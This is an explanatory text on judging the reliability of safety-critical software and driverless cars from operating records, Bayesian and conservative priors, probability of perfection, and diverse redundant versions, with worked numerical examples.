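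An update restarts the operating record, just as a repair restarts a series of tests, unless someone can justify carrying the earlier data across the change, as Daniels and Tudor allow. If the maker updated all 5,000 controllers a year ago, the current version has 44 million failure-free hours, a tenth of the advertised total.

### What the record of driverless cars now supports

Automated driving is the best-documented case of judging a system with trained components by its record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how many miles such a record would need. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would therefore have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would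 need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, which at the same rate would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

Ten years later, the American robotaxi operator Waymo has driven almost exactly the smaller mileage. Its data page, *Safety Impact*, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and compares the crash rate with that of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas.

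| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The human figure for injuries includes a correction for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

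These are the company's own calculations, though from crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. A separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, and 81% lower for crashes with injuries, which is very close to the company's own figure. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles. The researchers say in *Rise of the machines*, the study behind these figures, that coding crash reports by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow.

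There is now good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver on surface streets in the cities studied. Ten years ago, no driverless fleet had driven enough miles to show this.

The claim about deaths is not yet settled. Waymo's total mileage is within 2% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles after one fatal crash and about 580 million after two. It would also change if the benchmark were for city streets instead of the national average. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to test for a difference in them.

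The record provides little evidence of how Waymo's cars would perform in other conditions. The comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles, and the cities it covers get no appreciable snow. Its human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, because there are no public mileage figures for sober, attentive ones. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo used a somewhat tougher benchmark, drivers of recent car models, and found that Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. None of these results apply to other companies. Those companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them.

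An average can also hide poor performance in some of the conditions that a record covers. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a neural network that looks for people in pictures of traffic. It found 65% of them overall, and the large sample made this figure look very precise. But in fog at dawn or dusk, it found only five people out of 22. These cases made up less than a thousandth of the data, so they barely affected the average. In a city where a fifth of the cases came from such fog, the network might find only about 57% of people. Even that estimate is rough because there were just 22 fog cases, so Herd and colleagues propose keeping a separate estimate, with its own uncertainty, for each kind of situation.

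### When the software changes

Waymo's 271 million miles cover more than one system, because the company adds together the miles driven by many versions of its software, on old and new hardware. It argues that splitting the data would leave too few miles to detect differences, and that recent versions drove most of the miles.

The stability of the result is somewhat reassuring. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes, compared with 82% now, although the method of comparison has changed. This is better evidence about how the company produces software than about its latest release. If a bad update had made the cars as dangerous as an average human driver for the last 10 million miles, they would have had about 38 injury crashes in that period instead of the expected seven, but the reduction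 for the whole record would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Anyone tracking the new release separately would have seen the problem.

An old version's record cannot simply transfer to its replacement, but it should probably still count for something when engineers have good reason to think that the update did no harm. Suppose the record gives 99% confidence that the old version meets the bound, and the engineers are 98% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then meets the bound with a probability of at least 0.99 + 0.98 − 1, or 97%. The 98% needs its own evidence, such as checks on the new release before it goes into service.

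Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, warn against using the old version's probabilities as the prior for the new version and then updating on new tests, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is better. The result can be far too optimistic, although the method seems cautious.

For example, suppose the old controller has a 90% chance of a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and a 10% chance of a pfd of 10⁻², and the claim is that the new controller's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. If the assessor reuses these probabilities for the new controller, 1,000 clean tests practically rule out the bad possibility and raise confidence in the claim above 99.99%. But the update may have repaired most of the faults in the bad version and lowered its pfd to 2 × 10⁻⁴, a fiftyfold improvement that still fails to meet the claim. That version would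 have an 82% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so a clean result would raise confidence only from 90% to about 92%. The improvement would have made the remaining faults harder to find. The old record still justifies the initial 90%, but the assessor cannot use it to determine how much the new tests should raise confidence.

### Letting safe operation justify more of it

If only operation can provide the evidence, somebody has to operate the system before the evidence exists. Companies usually start with a small deployment and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) formalize this practice mathematically in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. They seek confidence that a vehicle will be safe for the next, limited period of use, rather than trying to show in advance that it will be safe over its whole life.

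A simplified case shows how it works. Before a vehicle goes into service, its engineers have confidence θ that it will never cause a serious accident. They make no assumption about its accident rate λ if they are wrong. After n miles without an accident, the chance of one in the next m miles is

(1 − θ) · e^(−λn) · (1 − e^(−λm)) / (θ + (1 − θ) · e^(−λn)).

To be cautious, the engineers use the λ that makes this chance largest. Before the vehicle has driven any miles, the worst case is that it crashes at once, so for θ = 0.9 the chance of a crash is 10%. After a million miles without a crash, the worst case is a vehicle between terrible and nearly safe, because a terrible one would almost certainly have crashed already and a nearly safe one is unlikely to crash soon. The chance of a crash is then at most 0.4% over the next 100,000 miles, 2.6% over the next million and 7.3% over the next ten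 million.

This argument works well for expanding in small steps but poorly for going from a pilot project to a national fleet. It also doesn't justify the first step, because the initial 90% has to come from other evidence. One option is to run the system in "shadow mode", where its decisions have no effect on the vehicle. As Herd and colleagues note, this collects field data without putting anyone at risk, although somebody still has to work out which decisions were right.

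The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same from one step to the next. A growing company tends to change both by updating the software and moving into new cities, and after each change the engineers need a separate argument that the earlier miles still count. In this simple version, a single accident caused by the vehicle also refutes the belief that it would never cause one. The engineers can then no longer have 90% confidence in that belief, and they need other grounds for putting the vehicle back on the road.

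## How prior evidence is combined with test results

The vehicle's engineers needed 90% confidence before its first mile, so road tests could not supply it. Assessors usually base such initial confidence on how a system was made, such as whether its developers followed a demanding standard, inspected every line of code, or built similar products that work well. In a Bayesian calculation, this evidence shapes the prior, the probabilities an assessor assigns before seeing any test results. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with those results. When the reliability target is demanding, the calculated confidence depends mostly on the prior, and people disagree about how strong a prior this kind of evidence can justify.

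### What a good track record is worth

Suppose the firm that writes the cut-off program has completed ten similar projects, and every product met its reliability requirement. Littlewood and Strigini treated such a record in 1993 as a series of independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of success. An observer with no idea of p gives every value between 0 and 1 the same weight. After n successes in n projects, Bayes' theorem gives p the density (n + 1)pⁿ, and averaging p over that density gives

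P(the next project succeeds) = ∫ p · (n + 1)pⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This formula is called the rule of succession. Ten successes give 11/12, so there is still one chance in twelve that the new program misses its requirement. Reaching 99% takes 98 successes in a row, and few firms have built 98 similar safety systems. An observer who already thinks highly of the firm's methods can start from a higher figure, but then ten successes add little to it. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that observers can usually justify a high starting figure, because software engineers have made many strong claims for their methods with little evidence.

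Even 11/12 is probably optimistic. The rule assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini ask how similar building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. The two projects may share a developer, tools and methods, but no one knows how much the remaining differences should lower an assessor's expectations.

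Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence for the Quantitative Assessment*, define two products as similar if an assessor, before either enters service, thinks neither is more likely to be the more reliable. The assessor can still expect their reliabilities to differ. This definition is precise enough to use in calculations, although it describes the assessor's opinion and not the products.

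In their model, each product has its own probability of failure on demand, drawn at random from a distribution for the whole product family. The assessor learns about this distribution by observing the family's members in service. A long record for one product shows a lot about that product but little about how much the family varies, and firms are far more likely to have plenty of data on a few products than some data on many. Littlewood and Wright's numerical examples suggest that even very dependable predecessors raise confidence in a new product only modestly. Adding a failure-free test of the new product helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the combination was not dramatically better than the test alone.

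### How much the starting belief decides

For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini worked out how strong a prior has to be. They described the observer's initial beliefs about the failure rate λ with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). The observer chooses a and b. The distribution is convenient because t₀ hours without a failure simply change b to b + t₀, as if b were hours of clean running already credited to the system. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

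P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a.

With a = 1 and b = 0, this is the t₀/(t₀ + t) of an observer with no prior knowledge.

Suppose the requirement is a median life of a million hours, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failing. The observer needs values of a and b that make the formula equal to one half for t = 1,000,000. One solution is a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. But with these values, the observer believed before the test that the system had a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the test raised this to 50%. In another solution, with a = 0.5, the probability before the test was 49.9%.

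The result does not depend much on the gamma distribution. Under any prior, the chance of surviving another million hours after passing the test equals the initial chance of surviving 1,001,000 hours divided by the initial chance of surviving the first 1,000. For the answer to be one half, the observer's initial chance for 1,001,000 hours must be half the initial chance of passing the test. The observer with a = 0.11 gave the system a 92% chance of passing, so the pass provided little new information.

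An observer can start with a weaker belief in the long life only if they expect the system to do badly in the test. Someone who gave the system a 20% chance of passing needs only a 10% initial belief in a life of a million hours. That person must think the system is probably either very unreliable or extremely reliable, and this belief needs its own evidence.

### Reasoning from a single stated belief

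Few assessors could defend a particular a and b. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), ask them for much less. The assessor states one claim and the confidence in it:

P(pfd ≤ y) = 1 − x,

where x is the assessor's doubt. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. Bishop and colleagues look for the one that gives the worst answer, so that the result is safe whichever of them the assessor would have chosen. The approach is now called conservative Bayesian inference.

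An engineer who is highly confident that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁵ may claim only 10⁻³ and treat that weaker figure as certain in the rest of the safety case. One question is whether this common, informal reasoning can be made rigorous. The number that can safely be used in the wider calculation is the probability that the system fails on the next demand, which is the mean of the assessor's prior distribution for the pfd.

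Before any testing, this average is largest if the favourable probability, 1 − x, sits exactly at y and the doubt x sits at a pfd of 1. The average is then

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy.

This calculation turned 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001 into a worst case of 0.011. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, the assessor's bound y is 0.0005 and the doubt x is 0.01, which gives 0.0105, or 21 times the bound. Because x and y enter the formula in the same way, the usable figure can never be smaller than the doubt. To use 10⁻³, an assessor would have to be 99.91% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. Bishop and colleagues call this disappointing and unlikely to be of practical interest.

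A few clean tests change the result a great deal. A system that always fails cannot pass even one demand, so it is no longer the worst case. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst prior still has only two points, with 1 − x at y and x at some other value z. After n failure-free demands, the probability of failure on the next one is

[y(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + zx(1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ],

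and the assessor uses the z that makes this largest. As in the vehicle example, the worst case is neither terrible nor nearly safe. For n = 50, the worst z is about 0.02, and such a system has a 36% chance of passing all fifty tests. The bound falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573, which is close to the original claim of 0.0005.

For a small doubt, the formula simplifies to roughly y + x/(2.7n). The 1% doubt adds 0.01 to the result before testing, but only about 0.00007 after 50 clean demands. By themselves, 50 clean demands support little more than a pfd below 0.06 with 95% confidence. They help so much here because the assessor's other evidence establishes the figure of 0.0005, and the tests only have to rule out much higher values.

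This works only if the doubt is about the system, since clean tests cannot remove doubt about the oracle.

The approximation also shows why test results still cannot support ultra-high reliability targets without very strong prior beliefs. Suppose the target is a pfd of 10⁻⁹ and the system has passed 100,000 demands. Even if the assessor's claim y is only half the target, the term x/(2.7n) cannot exceed the other half, so x can be at most 0.00014. The assessor would have to be 99.986% sure before the tests that the pfd was below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, likewise say that conservative inference can support such targets only with prior beliefs that strongly influence the result.

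### The possibility of no faults at all

The bound in the example never falls below 0.0005, however long the tests run, because the worst prior puts all the favourable probability exactly at y. After a million demands without failure, most assessors would conclude that the pfd was much lower. The assessor can lower the floor by stating an additional, stricter belief. For example, 5% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶ lowers the floor to 10⁻⁶, but it requires a judgement about the extreme tail of a distribution, which people are very poor at making.

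Bishop and colleagues prefer to ask for the probability that the pfd is exactly zero, which they call the probability of perfection. A perfect system has no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. It passes every test, so failure-free tests keep raising the probability of perfection, however small it was at first, and the bound falls towards zero. The table keeps y at 0.0005 and x at 0.01 and shows the effect of a 50% initial belief in perfection.

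| Clean demands | Bound with no belief in perfection | Bound with 50% belief in perfection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0102 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00032 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00019 |
| 10,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

The last figure in the right-hand column comes from the more general solution Salako and Muhammad published in 2025. After 10,000 demands, the worst case is a system that fails about once in 8,000 demands, because it could easily have passed. A system with a pfd of 0.0005 would almost certainly have failed by then. Bishop and colleagues left the 49% of probability between zero and y at y, no matter how long the tests ran, which would give a figure several times lower.

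A belief that a program is perfect also draws on a different kind of evidence. An assessor might reason that because a program's task and design are both very simple and parts of it have been formally verified, its developers may have got it completely right. Another assessor might judge a program too complex to be free of faults but still expect it to fail extremely rarely. Bishop and colleagues think real experts would be more comfortable with the first judgement. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) made an early case for this kind of reasoning in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*.

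The usual good practices in software development, such as inspections, proofs and stringent tests, aim to leave no faults, so they support a claim of perfection much better than a claim about a failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, say that there is no scientific basis for concluding that a given set of precautions achieves a failure rate below a given threshold. Software with no faults has a failure rate of zero, but if faults remain, even a reliable count of them would not give a failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others.

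The cut-off program is perfect in this sense if it never leaves the valve open when the tank is full, even if it has other faults, such as misspelled messages on its display. The network that looked for people in traffic pictures is not perfect, because it has already missed some of them.

### What a probability of perfection is good for

Many safety systems must operate for their whole working life without a single failure. To be 90% sure that a system will survive 10,000 demands, an assessor needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 10⁻⁵, and for 100,000 demands the pfd must be ten times lower. A 90% probability of perfection is enough for any number of demands. It also does not depend on the operational profile, because a fault-free program remains fault-free in a new plant if the range of demands and the correct responses are the same. In a system with two different channels,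 an assessor can also apply a probability of perfection to the simpler one.

Strigini and Povyakalo calculate how a prior belief that a system is perfect combines with a clean record, using the same worst-case reasoning as the step-by-step deployment of vehicles. Suppose a manufacturer believes there is a 50% probability that a safety system in its cars is perfect, and the fleet completes a year without a failure. The worst case is an imperfect system that had about a 41% chance of getting through that year without failing. The chance of another clean year is then at least 83%. An initial probability of 90% raises this to 97%. Over a very long future, the guaranteed minimum falls to the initial probability, because a year's record cannot rule out a fault that shows up once in a century.

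Regulators would probably not accept a probability that software is fault-free as sufficient evidence on its own. 90% confidence that an airliner's software has no catastrophic fault would literally satisfy the rule that catastrophic failures are not expected in the life of the whole fleet. But if the software did have such a fault, it might cause a crash on one flight in a hundred, and few people would accept a 10% chance of that. The manufacturer would also need evidence that the failure probability is fairly low even if a fault exists. That probability can be far higher than 10⁻⁹, so ordinary testing may be able to support the claim.

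As with the vehicle, one failure invalidates the argument, and an assessor with no other stated beliefs then has to assume the worst about the probability of failure on demand. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage because it matches what owners normally do when a product thought immune to design faults fails, which is to withdraw it until they have found the cause. The argument is less suitable for products whose users expect and tolerate occasional failures.

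### Where a probability of perfection could come from

One of the two sources Strigini and Povyakalo suggest is knowledge of how many faults programmers make and how many of them the checks catch. Suppose small programs like the cut-off contain two dangerous faults on average before verification, and verification catches 95% of them. An average of 0.1 faults then remains. If faults occur and escape detection independently, the chance that none is left is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The weak point is the 95%, because measuring it requires knowing how many faults the checks missed.

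The other source is a developer's earlier products. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, model a development process as producing a perfect program with some unknown probability. In their simplest example, an assessor starts by assigning a 5% chance that this probability is below 0.9 and a 10% chance that it is below 0.99. For simplicity, Zhao and colleagues also assume that every imperfect program has a pfd of 0.001.

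| Earlier products | Clean tests of each | Doubt that at least 90% of products are perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.05% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.05% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Testing each product a hundred times longer makes no noticeable difference, because 10,000 tests without a failure already practically rule out a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001. Adding more products helps a great deal, but writing forty more programs costs far more than running more tests, and Zhao and colleagues admit that so many similar products will seldom exist.

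The assumption about imperfect programs is unrealistic, and without it clean records can increase doubt instead of reducing it. In another example, the assessor states only two beliefs, one about how often the process produces perfect programs and one about how often it produces imperfect programs that pass all their tests. Ten products with clean records then raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because clean records are equally consistent with a process that produces perfect programs and one that produces many programs whose faults are too rare to show up in the tests. The assessor's two beliefs do not rule out the second kind of process, so the worst-case calculation shifts belief towards it.

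To get a useful answer, the assessor needs further assumptions. If the assessor adds another belief about perfect programs and is certain that fewer than 0.95% of all products are imperfect but pass their tests, ten clean products reduce the doubt to 2.1% and fifty reduce it to 0.05%. If that ceiling is 10%, ten clean products again leave the doubt slightly above 5%. The conclusion therefore depends on how many hidden faults the process leaves, which the assessor cannot learn from clean test records.

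### Cautious for one claim and rash for another

Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who divides the possible values of the software's probability of failure on demand into any number of ranges and gives a probability for each. They calculate the lowest probability, consistent with these beliefs, that the software will handle its next m demands correctly. Their solution also covers software that has already failed some tests, whereas much of the earlier work assumed no failures.

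One of their comparisons shows how much the details of a prior can affect the number of tests needed. To support the claim that the software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands, an assessor who treats all values of the pfd as equally likely needs 4,602 clean tests. A second assessor assigns the same probabilities to the pfd being below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or above 10⁻⁴, but makes no assumption about how it is spread within each range. This assessor needs 46,861 clean tests, about 42,000 more, because the first assumed an even spread that no evidence supported.

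If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. A failure can also make the claim permanently impossible to support. In the worst case, all the probability in the lowest range belonged to perfect software, which the failure rules out. The best pfd the assessor can then establish is the upper edge of the middle range. If that edge is above about 0.0002, no number of later successes is enough, because software with such a pfd would not meet the claim. Salako and Muhammad reject the objection that this is too pessimistic, because it shows only that the assessor's stated beliefs were too weak to support the claim.

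They also warn that conservatism in this method is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior depends on the claim and on the test results, so an assessor has to find it again whenever either changes. Bishop and colleagues give the example of their bound on the chance of failure at the next demand. The bound is safe for that purpose, but an assessor cannot call it p and calculate the chance of surviving the next m demands as (1 − p)^m, because that claim has a different worst prior.

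Strigini and Povyakalo show that a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to overconfident conclusions. Suppose an assessor gives a system a 50% probability of perfection and, if it is imperfect, treats all probabilities of failure on demand from 0 to 1 as equally likely. An imperfect system would then fail on half of its demands on average. Because such a system would probably fail early in testing, a clean record quickly convinces the assessor that the system is perfect. After 1,000 demands without failure, the calculated chance of any failure in the next 1,000 is 0.05%. The worst case consistent with the same 50% belief is 17%, more than 300 times higher.

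In another example, Salako and Zhao found that confidence collapsed when test results were clustered. A prior that is safe for independent demands may not be safe for correlated ones.

### Where the doubt comes from

Conservative inference needs only a few numbers from the assessor, but these still depend on the assessor's judgement. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and horse-racing bookmakers do in Strigini and Povyakalo's textbook examples. An expert on safety-critical software sees relatively few products. Most of the good ones never fail while under observation, so the expert does not learn whether a product's probability of failure on demand (pfd) was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶. Strigini and Povyakalo conclude that it would be unusual for such an expert to describe a product's pfd accurately.

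An error in x matters less as the amount of testing increases. In the example with y = 0.0005, suppose the assessor should have stated a doubt of 10% instead of 1%. After 50 clean demands, the correct bound is 0.0013, more than double the 0.00057 the assessor would have used. After 1,000 clean demands, the bounds are 0.00054 and 0.00050, and a doubt of 50% would give 0.00078. Testing can therefore correct a poor initial judgement for targets like those of a reactor's protection software. For a target of 10⁻⁹, feasible testing corrects almost nothing, so a tenfold error in x makes the result nearly ten times worse.

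Better data would reduce the reliance on judgement, but hardly anyone collects them. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what reliability to expect from following the practices it recommends for a given integrity level. No one recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, either. Such a record would be direct evidence of how likely verified software is to be perfect.

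Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, explains that researchers cannot judge a standard by counting how many fewer faults or failures it leads to, because good safety-critical software should reveal no faults after construction and no failures in service. Rushby proposes to test the whole chain of reasoning experimentally. Assessors would use compliance with a standard to judge how confident they can be that the software has no faults, then use this confidence to predict failure-free operation. The software's later behaviour would show whether the predictions were sound.

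### Disputes over putting numbers on confidence

According to Littlewood and Strigini, engineers who oppose assigning probabilities to design faults also think that demanding such figures from suppliers wastes resources. These critics want better assurance practices, but without attempts to quantify the results. Strigini and Povyakalo describe another long-standing objection in computer science, which holds that software can be made correct and therefore ought to be, so there should be no unreliability to measure.

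Littlewood and Strigini reply that the critics cannot avoid probability. Someone who recommends one set of practices over another presumably expects systems that meet it to have fewer accidents. That is a claim about frequencies, and settling a disagreement about it requires probabilities. The argument for correct software also fits the Bayesian approach better than its supporters may think. A programmer who believes that careful work produces fault-free programs can say how often it does so, and that figure is a probability of perfection.

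The reply shows that the question is about probabilities, but not that anyone can answer it well, and the critics have a point there. If assessors write down a doubt of 0.00014 because the target requires it, they are only stating a hope, and putting it as a number adds nothing. Conservative inference at least makes this visible, because anyone can work backwards from the final claim to the belief it required.

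Zhao and colleagues hope that this will improve negotiations between a regulator and a company that wants a licence. The company would present the seven numbers behind its confidence in perfection, and the two sides could argue about each one, so the regulator would not have to take that confidence on trust. But one of the seven is the upper limit on imperfect products that still pass their tests. Its value can determine whether a clean record counts for or against the company, and it is probably the number for which either side has the least evidence.

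## What redundant and diverse versions can add

Neither testing nor a defensible prior can support a claim that a single program's failure rate is close to one in a billion hours. Hardware engineers can support such a claim by duplicating parts, because two computers with separate casings and power supplies seldom break down at the same moment. N-version programming applies the same idea to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and a voter outputs the majority's answer.

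Butler and Finelli show how much this would achieve if the versions failed independently. With three versions, the vote can go wrong only through a coincident failure, in which at least two versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on a given run with probability p, then

P(at least two fail) = 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3p².

Three versions that each fail once in a million runs would together fail in about 3 × 10⁻¹² of runs, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one run per second. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁶ for each version with 99% confidence takes about 14 million failure-free runs in all, whereas showing 3 × 10⁻¹² directly would take about 1.5 trillion. This reduction in testing depends entirely on multiplying the versions' failure probabilities, which is valid only if they fail independently. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the chance of failure in an hour anywhere from zero to about one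 in a hundred.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

By the mid-1980s, paired programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. Some supporters also wanted to use two versions as each other's oracle, so that engineers could run huge numbers of tests and assume an answer was right whenever the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that both uses relied on the assumption that versions fail independently, which nobody had properly tested.

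Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007 per input. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The result was about 100 standard deviations from the prediction, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

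About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent mathematically but not in limited-precision arithmetic. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, handled the case where the angle is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes. Programs from different universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the shared mistakes.

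The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later experiments by other researchers also found that versions fail together too often. Even so, Burns and Littlewood note in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that voting among three versions brought considerable benefits on average in Knight and Leveson's data. But nobody can say how large the benefit is for one particular system.

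### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller, extending earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee, explained how programs written independently can fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a given method fails on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both fail on x is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x). Averaging this over the operational profile gives

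P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both teams. Suppose the factory's power dips during one in a hundred fillings of the tank. Each team's program has a one in ten chance of mishandling such a filling and never fails on any other. Each program then has an average pfd of 0.001, and multiplying the two gives one joint failure in a million fillings. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in ten thousand. Even if the teams worked separately, one program fails only when the power has dipped, so its failure raises the other's chance of failing from one in a thousand to one in ten.

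If the teams used methods with different weak points, the covariance could be zero or even negative, and a negative covariance would make the pair do better than independence predicts. This is a good reason to have the teams use different methods as well as work separately. But an assessor who knows both pfds still needs the covariance and has no obvious way to work it out from the design.

### Why a century of testing may not reveal the problem

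Could engineers measure how often the versions fail together? Butler and Finelli, adapting an argument by Miller, show why this doesn't help with ultra-high reliability. Write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the failures of the three versions on one input. Without assuming independence,

P(system fails) = P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁ and E₂ and E₃).

Any two versions failing together count as a system failure, so no pair can be more likely to fail together than the system is to fail. If the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁹, every pair's probability of failing together must be too. If the versions fail independently, that probability is the product of their individual failure probabilities, which are large enough for engineers to measure by testing. Without independence, engineers have to measure the joint probability directly, which takes as much testing as measuring the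 reliability of one ultra-reliable program.

Suppose each of three versions has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing in any hour, and two or more fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. If the versions failed independently, that rate would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a century of continuous testing, there would be about 26 version failures and a 92% chance that no two versions ever failed together. The testers would then have good reason to believe in independence, even though the system's rate of coincident failures would be more than 300 times what they had calculated.

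Butler and Finelli leave open the possibility that somebody will find a formula for joint failures based on quantities that are easier to measure. The formula would need testing, though, and experiments could test it only on programs that fail together often enough to observe. For modest reliability targets, the objection largely disappears, because engineers can test the voted system as a whole without assuming that the versions fail independently.

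### A complex channel beside a possibly perfect one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) introduces a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two programs fail independently. The idea came from the Sizewell B reactor, which has two protection systems, one much simpler than the other.

Suppose the factory installs two separate cut-offs, each with its own valve. Channel A is an elaborate controller that nobody believes is free of faults, but engineers have tested it and know its pfd, p_A. Channel B is a float that breaks a circuit when the liquid gets too high. It is so simple that it may well be perfect, and p_B is the probability that it is not perfect.

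The tank overflows only if both channels fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, this can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system's pfd is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

The last step needs no assumption about hard demands. B's imperfection is a permanent property of B, not an event on a particular demand, so once p_A is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Learning that B has failed on that same demand can change it, because a failure of either version is evidence that the demand is hard.

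If p_A is 0.001 and p_B is 0.01, the bound is 10⁻⁵. Testing could support the figure for A with 4,603 clean fillings, but it would take about 460,000 to show 10⁻⁵ directly. The result depends on several conditions:

- Either channel can make the plant safe by itself, and the two share almost no equipment.
- B has no fault that could let the tank overflow, which is more than meeting its written specification.
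- B has never failed a test. If it does, the factory has to replace the whole channel.
- Engineers account for hardware breakdowns separately.

The assessor also has to know p_A and p_B, but in practice has only beliefs about them, and these beliefs may be linked. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that everyone misunderstood what the tank needs. If they did, A fails on 1% of demands and B has a 50% chance of being imperfect. Otherwise, A fails on 0.01% of demands and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The averages are about 0.0011 for A and 0.059 for B, and multiplying them gives 0.000064. The correct average of the product is 0.0005, almost eight times as high.

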